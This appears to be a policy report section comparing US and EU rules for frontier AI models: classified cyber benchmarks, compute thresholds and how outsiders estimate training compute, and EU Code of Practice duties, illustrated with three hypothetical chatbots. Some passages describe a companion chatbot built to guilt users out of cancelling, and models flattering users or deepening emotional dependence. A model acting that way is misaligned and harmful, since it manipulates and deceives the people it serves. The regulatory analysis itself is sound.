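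The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* suggests the benchmark could signal a different approach from the compute thresholds the federal government used before. For A's developer, the model's score on cyber tasks would be the important result. B would use the same model and inherit whatever review that model had received. C's model could qualify in principle, since a small model can be good at hacking, but the framework officials wrote under the order seems to exclude it.

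#### What has come out about the framework

The White House announced in early August that it had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

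Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a briefing on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. There was no clear definition of "state of the art". A month later, sources told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that companies still had questions about which models were covered. One source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

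The framework also provides that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This excludes C's model and much larger open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. A company could build a popular chatbot on one of those without the model ever undergoing federal review, whereas in the EU an open-source model with systemic risk is subject to the full duties. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told industry executives at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, though no other outlet seems to have confirmed this.

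Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 to obtain the unpublished framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first batch of records came quickly, but almost all of its 132 pages were blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On October 30, four of the government defendants withheld all 30 records they had found. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the index that the government had to provide. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. The site had found no court ruling on the matter by early November.

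The same index describes 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, as messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore treating at least one model as covered, apparently before they had finished the framework.

#### How voluntary it is

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can't really refuse. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The administration reportedly approved the release on July 8, and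 Forlini (2026) dates the model's public debut to July 9.

The think tank criticizes the administration, and it is inferring that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI's own statements are good evidence that the government delayed a major release by about two weeks without any licensing law. A scheme like this can affect a consumer chatbot even when its developer has no legal duty to take part. Users don't know what the government tested or what it concluded, so it is harder to say what they get in return.

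In September the White House added a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing, which six companies signed. It needs no threshold because it covers companies that sign it. The six later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A's developer could join, but B's start-up and C's maker would probably never be invited.

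### Making the review compulsory

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, would make government access to models mandatory. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the government access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

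Two events would trigger a review: a covered model's first release, and its deployment after a substantial modification. The second could matter a great deal for chatbots because developers often update the models behind them. A review can last 60 days with its extension, so a developer that made a substantial change every two months could be under review almost continuously. Much would depend on what counts as substantial. A new persona for Chatbot B would leave A's model unchanged, so that alone seems unlikely to trigger a review.

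Unlike the executive order, the bill also looks beyond cyberattacks to weapons. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

| | EU designation | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Capabilities or impact equal to the most advanced models | A classified level of cyber capability | Release or substantial modification of a covered foundation model |
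| Who decides or sets the rules | European Commission | Director of the NSA | Commerce Department, with other agencies |
| Who examines the model | Its provider | The federal government | NSA |
| Time allowed before release | No fixed review period | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
| Can the developer decline? | No | Yes, on paper | No |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Framework finished but unpublished | In House committees |

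### What a capability test gains and loses

A capability threshold measures something close to the danger itself. A cyber test could catch a strong hacking model that a developer distilled with too little compute to reach a compute threshold, while a huge model that can't hack would pass. This is a strong reason to favour testing if a regulator is worried about dangerous models that are cheap to build.

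If a rule covers only models with a dangerous ability, someone has to test for that ability before the rule can be applied. Nobody can look closely at every small model that a company fine-tunes, so compute remains attractive as an initial filter. American civilian testing capacity is also limited. The main civilian testing centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

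Capability tests also come later than compute estimates. Letting developers consult the government during development helps, but a model that scores below the threshold may still gain abilities from further training.

Benchmark scores are also imprecise. If a benchmark has 100 independent hacking tasks and a pass mark of 60, a model with a 55% chance of solving each task would still pass nearly one time in five by luck. The developer could also change the score by giving the model better tools or more time. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a whole system.

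It makes sense to keep some of the test secret because developers could train their models on published questions, and the questions might reveal ways to attack real software. There is less reason to keep the rest of the framework secret, such as how a developer asks for a review or who takes part in it. A start-up can quickly check its training compute against a threshold of 10^26, but it needs officials' help to check its model against a classified threshold. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework for similar reasons. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Fortune (2026) reports that some of those developers also worry customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

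The choice of which dangers to test for matters most for companion apps. The NSA might examine A's model thoroughly and find that it gives hackers little help. That finding would be useful and would also apply to the model inside Chatbot B. But a cyber benchmark does not test whether B's persona encourages a lonely teenager to withdraw from friends, or how it answers someone who mentions suicide. The American AI Security Act would add biological and chemical weapons, but that would not cover these behaviours either. The EU's criteria are broader and leave the Commission more room for judgement, but a designation would still put the testing duty on the company that made the model, which may never have seen the persona.

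## Working out whether the model behind a chatbot is over the line

Nobody outside the government can check a model against the NSA's classified benchmark. Anyone with a calculator can compare one with a compute threshold, though, if its developer has published a few facts. There are four steps:

1. Find out which model or models answer the chatbot's users.
2. Find a published figure for each model's training compute, or estimate one.
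3. Adjust the figure to match what the law counts.
4. Compare the result with the threshold, allowing for error in the estimate.

This is easy for an open-weight model with a good technical report. For the closed models behind the most popular chatbots, the process usually stalls at the second step and sometimes at the first.

### Finding the model

The developer's help pages are the best place to start. OpenAI and Anthropic list the models on each plan and explain when their software switches between them. Companion apps can be harder to check, because the start-up behind Chatbot B may not name its supplier and Chatbot C's maker may not say which model it downloaded. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, since its developer can instruct it to use any name.

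Even specialists have to trust the supplier about which closed model they are using. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compare a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work with several closed rivals. They could reach those rivals only through the suppliers' servers, and could not rule out that a supplier was routing some requests elsewhere. A server could in principle attach a certificate to each reply, tying it cryptographically to one set of parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered such certificates.

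### Estimating from parameters and training data

The simpler method is the formula given earlier: six times the number of parameters in use, times the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept it for large language models. Here it is for three invented models:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25 (EU)? | Over 10^26 (US states)? |
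|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 x 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 x 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 20 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 x 10^24 | No | No |

Suppose the first of these is the model behind Chatbots A and B, the second is a cheaper model that A's developer also sells, and the last is the one C's maker downloaded. All three exceed 10^23, so in the EU each would normally count as a general-purpose AI model.

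The Commission asks developers for an estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30%. For A's model, that margin gives a range from 8.4 x 10^25 to about 1.6 x 10^26, which includes the American threshold. For an outsider whose estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, the range is 6 x 10^25 to 2.4 x 10^26. Even the lowest of these figures is six times the EU's threshold, so a rough estimate is enough to show that A's model is over it. A rough estimate is also enough to show that C's model is under the EU's threshold, because it would stay well below 10^25 even if the true figure were double the estimate. The middle model is harder to place because its range includes the EU's threshold, as A's includes the American one.

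The most common serious mistake is using the wrong parameter count. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. The model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so the formula gives 9.7 x 10^24 when the 49 billion figure is used. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 x 10^26 and lead to the conclusion that the model was over every threshold.

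The correct figure for V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold, and it covers pre-training alone. The Commission also counts later training, so the model would be above 10^25 if any further stages used a little over 3% as much computation as pre-training. DeepSeek should know whether they did, but an outsider can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. The Commission expects a developer in this position to monitor the model's total computation throughout its life, and to notify the Commission if the model is going to cross the threshold.

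### Estimating from chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved on average. Developers often report "chip-hours", which is N multiplied by the running time in hours.

*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small European language model, shows how a developer can classify its own model under the AI Act with this method. Pre-training took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which each ran at 21% of peak speed, or 65.5 trillion operations per second. That comes to 5.5 x 10^22 operations. The developer repeated the calculation for each later stage, where the chips ran less efficiently, and reached a total of 5.7 x 10^22.

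Utilisation is the hardest of these inputs for an outsider to guess. The Commission assumes 50% in its own worked examples. Anyone who applied that assumption to EngGPT2's pre-training hours would get about 1.3 x 10^23, more than twice the developer's figure and on the other side of the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. (The developer considers EngGPT2 a general-purpose model anyway. The Commission allows for this when a model below the line is unusually versatile.)

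A rough estimate may be enough to show that a very large model is over the line. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 4. The Commission gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that makes about 4.4 x 10^26 operations. Utilisation would have to be below about 11% for the total to fall under the American threshold of 10^26. The chip-hours are much less certain than the speed, because Epoch AI extrapolated them from what it knew about the previous model, Grok-3, and from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. But at 50% utilisation, the estimate of chip-hours would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 4 to be under the threshold.

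### What each law counts

An estimate of pre-training compute is rarely the figure the law uses. California's S.B. 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that finishes pre-training at 9 x 10^25 operations would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 1.1 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Adding that much, 12% of the pre-training compute, is no longer unusual.

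The EU's total is also cumulative, but the European Commission explains at greater length what counts toward it. As a general rule, the developer should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and must count any that directly changes its parameters. If the developer builds on existing parameters, for example by merging two models, the computation that produced those parameters counts too.

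Several things do not count:

- safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, even if the staff learned something useful from them;
- auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training;
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distilled this one.

The Commission treats the parent's *output* differently. If the parent generates training text that is not publicly accessible, the developer has to count the computation used to generate it, including any text the developer discarded. Suppose A's model had generated 2 trillion of the tokens used to train the 20-billion-parameter model behind C. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text would have taken 1.6 x 10^24 operations and brought the small model's total to 3.4 x 10^24. If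 the developer had kept only the best tenth of the parent's output, the parent would have generated 20 trillion tokens, using 1.6 x 10^25 operations. That would put the small model over the EU's threshold, mostly because of discarded text. An outsider who knew only the model's size and the length of its training data would have estimated that it was far below the threshold.

Using lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce a developer's compute total in either California or the EU. California's S.B. 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

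### When someone else has modified the model

When a company fine-tunes another developer's model, the result may count as a new model with a new provider. The vetoed S.B. 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations would have created another covered model. S.B. 53 uses a cumulative total of operations instead.

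Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third as much compute as training the original did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same additional data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore have applied to minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

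The guidelines also cover companies that do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the company uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24. For any other general-purpose model it uses a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 x 10^22.

C's maker can work out the original figure because the model's developer published its size and training data. The figure is 1.8 x 10^24 operations, so the one-third threshold is 6 x 10^23. Suppose the maker fine-tuned the model on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times. That is 300 million tokens, which takes 6 x 20 billion x 300 million = 3.6 x 10^19 operations. To become a model provider, the maker would need to do nearly 17,000 times as much training, or about 5 trillion tokens. Even under the fallback rule, the fine-tuning would use less than 1/900 of the threshold.

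The start-up behind Chatbot B is even further from the threshold, because writing a persona uses no training compute. If the start-up paid to fine-tune A's model through the API, the Commission would first ask who had made the modification. The Commission suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor, and A's developer would still have that control.

Thomson Reuters is a real company that comes much closer. It took Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it for three more weeks. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $450,000, which allows a rough estimate of the compute used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, and its research summary puts the compute at about 5 x 10^26 operations. At that rate, $450,000 would buy about 4.6 x 10^23 operations. The original Qwen model has 17 billion active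 parameters, so this would exceed a third of the original compute only if Alibaba had used fewer than about 13.5 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek used 32 trillion for V4-Flash, a model of similar active size. If Alibaba used a similar number, the modification took about 14% of the original compute, and Thomson Reuters is not the provider of the model. Its newer chips may have done more work per dollar than Grok 4's, but even double the estimate would stay below a third.

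But if Thomson Reuters could not know or estimate the original figure, the fallback threshold of 3.3 x 10^22 would apply, and on the same rough estimate its modification would be nearly 14 times that threshold. The fallback is much stricter here than the main rule, so a company can become a provider because another developer did not publish a figure. Thomson Reuters would presumably argue that an estimate was possible. The guidelines are not binding and describe the one-third figure as indicative, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach it for now.

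### Estimates for well-known chatbots

Epoch AI has published the most useful estimates of training compute for named models. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and training data, or its hardware and training time, Epoch uses one of the two methods above. Otherwise, it often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | How firm it is | Over 10^26? |
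|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 x 10^25 | Low precision | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 x 10^25 | Low precision | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 x 10^25 | Low precision | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 x 10^26 | Speculative | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 x 10^26 | High precision | Yes |
| Grok 4 | About 5 x 10^26 | Based on vague company statements | Very probably |

All six are above the EU's threshold on these figures. "High precision" is Epoch AI's label, which for Grok-3 means an estimate based on training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a likely range of 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26, which includes the American threshold. When the researchers tested their benchmark method on models whose compute they already knew, it was wrong by an average factor of 2.2, and in some cases by as much as a factor of five.

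A newer model is not necessarily a bigger one, as OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such increase would have required 10^27 operations for GPT-5's pre-training. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

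They attribute this to new methods for training reasoning models, which allowed a developer to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. These methods need a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it probably pushed them as far as it could on a smaller one. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI may well have used more computation on GPT-5 if experiments are included. The EU would also exclude most of those experiments.

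We cannot tell from this whether GPT-5 is above or below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5, and its figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its table lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 x 10^25 operations. In its article on GPT-5, however, Epoch AI uses a cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and adds in a footnote that the real cost may have been only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimates, $200 million would buy about 2 x 10^26 operations. If GPT-4.5 used that much compute, a model that used less could be above or below the American threshold.

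### Has any model passed 10^26?

xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed S.B. 53, and Epoch AI identifies it as the first model in its data above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is therefore almost certainly wrong that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it describes as "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

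The claim about orders of magnitude is easier to reject, because it does not depend on Grok. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and its estimated compute is already about a fifth of the threshold. If the threshold were several orders of magnitude above current models, they would be at around 10^23 or 10^24, which was far behind the frontier by 2025. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered by the law, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model qualifies. Both could be true if all those companies had started larger training runs but not finished them, because S.B. 53 also covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

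*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment, October 2025) reports that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. The evidence is good for xAI but weaker for OpenAI, since Epoch AI's table has no numerical estimate for an OpenAI model above 10^26. All of these are outsiders' estimates, not totals that developers have calculated under California's counting rule and published.

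### What is missing for the closed models of 2026

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, as it had since at least September 2025. It also finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a much larger run should have followed within a year. It seems more likely that one did, and that outsiders lack the information to show it, than that growth slowed.

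To estimate the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, an outsider would need to know either the number of active parameters and training tokens or the chip-hours and utilisation. For a proper legal count, they would also need to know how much reinforcement learning and privately generated training text was used. Benchmark scores can no longer substitute for these figures. Epoch AI did not use them for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how long they reason before answering, and the leading chatbots now rely heavily on such models.

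Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates can show that a company had enough chips to train a model above 10^26 operations, but not how many it used for a particular model.

It is still reasonable to infer that GPT-6 Astra is over the American threshold. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has since had access to far more chips. But this inference rests on a forecast and a guess about how much compute OpenAI used, and the same kind of reasoning failed for GPT-5 a year earlier. Regulators can ask the developer for its compute figure, and the EU requires that figure to two significant figures with an explanation of the method. They would have trouble checking it, though. *Hardware-Level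 Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism in existing rules for verifying what a developer reports.

### When free users get a smaller model

Chatbot A has so far given every user the same model. Suppose its developer now saves money by moving free users to its 100-billion-parameter model and keeping the 400-billion-parameter one for subscribers. The free users' model would be above the EU's threshold but well below the American one. If the developer moved them to a model the size of C's instead, that model would be below both. The chatbot's name and interface would stay the same, and the developer could truthfully advertise that its flagship model had gone through every test the law requires.

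A router makes the split harder to see because it chooses a model for each message. If it sends four in five messages to the small model, a subscriber paying for the large one still gets most replies from a model below the threshold.

According to OpenAI's help pages, free users of ChatGPT get GPT-5.6 Luna, while GPT-6 Astra is reserved for the Pro setting. Whether Luna was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or even fewer than 10^25, has to be inferred from its speed and price. There is some precedent for a smaller model falling below 10^25. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with more than 10^25 operations and probably trained the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini with fewer, though it has no direct figures for any of them.

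DeepSeek's two V4 models are the best-documented pair. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 x 10^24 operations. The figure for V4-Pro is 9.7 x 10^24. If later training took Pro over the EU's threshold, Flash would need four times its pre-training compute to cross it too. A chatbot that used Flash for easy questions and Pro for hard ones could then switch between a model above the threshold and one below it within a single conversation.

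In the EU, a small model's own training compute may not settle whether it is over the threshold. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, from the start of that run onwards. If A's developer compressed its flagship to make a cheaper version, the two would probably count as one model with one set of duties. If it trained the small model separately from the beginning, they would be two models with separate compute totals. Distillation is harder to classify. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where a model begins and ends, but also leaves the parent's training compute out of the distilled model's total. To apply the rule to Luna, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI made it, as well as how large it is.

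## Applying the EU rules to a chatbot

Releasing a chatbot in the EU brings the model inside it under the AI Act. The European Commission lists building a model into a web chatbot or mobile app among its examples of placing a model on the market.

Only a model's first release in the EU counts as placing it on the market. If A's developer was already selling API access there before Chatbot B launched, the launch changes nothing for the model. A's developer remains the model's provider, and the start-up is the provider of a system.

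The rules can have odder results when a model is supplied from outside the EU. Suppose A's developer sells access to its model only in the United States, and the start-up uses that model to offer Chatbot B in France. The Commission would consider the model placed on the EU market through B and treat A's developer as its provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding EU use "in a clear and unequivocal way", but then the start-up becomes the provider of the model as well as the app. The start-up would have to run adversarial tests on a very large model that it cannot inspect. If the licence of C's open-weight model ruled out use in the EU, C's maker could also become a model provider, however little fine-tuning it had done.

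### What the developer of a large model must do

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission lists four duties for their providers:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models;
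- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

A's model is subject to all four unless its developer rebuts the presumption. The much smaller model inside C is subject to none of them unless the Commission designates it. Its developer has only the duties in Article 53, which cover every general-purpose model: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The technical documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and give the results, but Article 53 does not prescribe any tests.

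A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write either set of documentation. Many open-weight models may not qualify for this exemption. For example, a licence is too restrictive if it requires a separate agreement once an app passes a certain number of monthly users.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the practical detail on Article 55. The independent experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Article 55 duties and show that its alternative way of doing so is adequate. The Commission suggests that such a developer compare its measures with the code's, and warns that it may ask non-signatories for information and model access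 more often.

For a developer that signs, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess risks and what level it will accept. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
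3. It analyses each risk by gathering background information, evaluating the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they are not, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and return to step 2.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The report must include the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
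6. It monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents and updates the report when its reasoning no longer holds. For its most capable models it normally sends an update at least every six months.

The developer itself decides what is acceptable at step 4, but must justify the decision to the AI Office. Competition can influence that decision because some frameworks have a "marginal-risk" clause that lets a developer consider going further if a rival has released a potentially unsafe system. Signatories discussed these clauses with the AI Office in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office insisted that developers use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

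The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Evaluation teams should have enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days.

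The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but Chatbot A's developer must still evaluate its model as it expects the model to be used, including with the software and tools around it. The report to the AI Office includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. After release, a developer that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model inside that chatbot. If the developer later gives Chatbot A long-term memory or turns it into a companion, and the change undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risks, it must update the report.

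For other companies' products, the developer has to consider the uses it plans for the model and known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own. Companion apps are so common that A's developer could hardly claim it did not foresee them, but it would not have to test B's particular persona.

### Harmful manipulation

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to ordinary chatbot use. Few people use a chatbot to design a weapon or attack a power grid, but any long conversation gives the model opportunities to influence the user.

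The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises conversations over several turns and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

A propaganda operation that used A's model to hold thousands of friendly conversations with voters before an election would clearly fit, as would a scheme to deceive a central banker over several weeks.

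Chatbot B is a harder case. Suppose the start-up instructs the companion to sound hurt when a user mentions cancelling, and to bring up private memories that make it harder to leave. The pressure is deliberate, personal and spread over many turns. Each conversation involves only one subscriber, but the same instructions apply in all of them, and B might have two million users, which would be a large population. The definition could reasonably cover this. A's developer would probably argue that the code links manipulation to the undermining of democratic processes and fundamental rights, and that persuading people to keep a cheap subscription is not comparable. The code gives no example that settles the question.

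Flattery fits less well. A chatbot might agree with a user's delusion because its training rewarded agreeable answers, and "strategic" is a poor description of a result nobody planned. However, the code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which does not seem to require intent. The code also lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of risk. A's developer should therefore look for this behaviour, but could probably defend leaving it out of its conclusions about manipulation.

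#### What a manipulation test could measure

The code's general examples of evaluation methods include simulations, adversarial testing and studies with human participants, but it does not prescribe a particular test for manipulation. A developer could ask 2,000 people for their views on a policy, then have half discuss it with the model for thirty minutes and the rest discuss something unrelated. It would then ask everyone again. If support rose by seven percentage points in the first group and two in the second, the model's persuasion would account for about five points.

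This would be a decent measure of political persuasion, but it would not show whether a companion chatbot could gradually talk someone out of seeing their friends, because that might take months and the chatbot would know far more about the person. A team with 20 business days can simulate parts of a six-month relationship but cannot observe a whole one.

The way developers must grade risk adds to the problem. For each of the four listed risks, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also include the model's tendencies in these tiers, but do not have to. Capability is a sensible basis for grading the risk of hacking, because a model that cannot find a vulnerability is unlikely to exploit one. For a companion chatbot, tendencies may matter more. A very persuasive model that leaves people to make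 their own decisions could reach a higher tier than a less persuasive one that flatters everybody.

The exception for similarly safe models has the same weakness. Suppose A's developer moves its free users to the 100-billion-parameter model, which is also above the EU's threshold. The developer could skip outside evaluation for manipulation if the smaller model scores no higher than the flagship on relevant benchmarks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and the developer knows of no difference that materially increases the risk. But a smaller model might score lower on persuasion and still flatter people more often. The last condition should exclude such a model, but only if the developer has checked for that difference.

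Evidence from real use could fill some of these gaps. According to CADE, the AI Office explained at the July meeting how analysing the use of released models can support monitoring and risk assessment. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logs and research with outside scientists. A's developer could use them to see whether long conversations in its own chatbot end differently from short ones. The developer also processes B's messages, but the start-up behind B is better placed to see whether a user cancelled, complained or came back many times a day.

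Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except where earlier disclosure would be unusually dangerous. An outside researcher studying emotional manipulation could apply, but the access is meant for studying systemic risk, and the developer chooses the selection criteria.

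### Self-harm, emotional dependence and children

None of these is among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but the code may still cover them. When a developer looks for further systemic risks, it must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include "public mental health". A's developer therefore cannot ignore suicide or emotional dependence when it lists these further risks.

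It can, however, remove them at the next stage. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Chatbots with tens of millions of users plausibly meet the impact and scale requirements. The first requirement is harder to meet because small models can also encourage emotional dependence. If C's model can do so with far less training compute, A's developer can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The larger developer could then point to a less regulated product to help justify not assessing the same harm.

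That argument is not conclusive. Advanced models may remember more about a person and respond more convincingly, which could make dependence deeper or more common. The code also gives hateful content and child sexual abuse material as examples of what to consider, and weaker models can produce both. A cautious developer would test for self-harm and dependence anyway, but if a developer didn't and documented why, the AI Office would have a difficult case against it under the code.

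The code is even less specific about children. It lists child sexual abuse material as an example of a risk to consider and suggests research on how models affect vulnerable groups, but it has no separate requirement to test how a model behaves with a child.

The reporting rules are broader than the testing rules. If a developer establishes or reasonably suspects that its model was directly or indirectly involved in someone's death, it must send an initial report within 10 days of becoming aware of the involvement. For serious harm to physical or mental health, it has 15 days. The developer could therefore have to report a suicide that followed months of conversations with Chatbot A, even if it had never had to test for self-harm. Such an incident could also be a reason to update the risk assessment.

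This duty also applies when the model is used in Chatbot B. A's developer must review sources such as media reports, police reports and social media posts, and help other companies and users report incidents to it or to the authorities. The Act's incident rules for AI systems cover only high-risk ones, so the start-up has no matching general duty, and A's developer may first learn of a death involving B from a newspaper.

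### What a company owes when it builds on another's model

The start-up behind Chatbot B and the maker of Chatbot C have only the duties that apply to systems, unless they modify a model heavily enough to become its provider. In that case, the Commission would require them to document only their changes. A company that heavily modified A's model would also take on the Article 55 duties, because the Commission would presume that the new version had systemic risk too.

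The start-up has little control over the model, but it is entitled to information about it. A's developer must give it documentation on the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, the requirements for integrating it, and the kinds of data used to develop it. The start-up can also file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the rules. C's maker may receive no such documentation if the open-source exemption applies.

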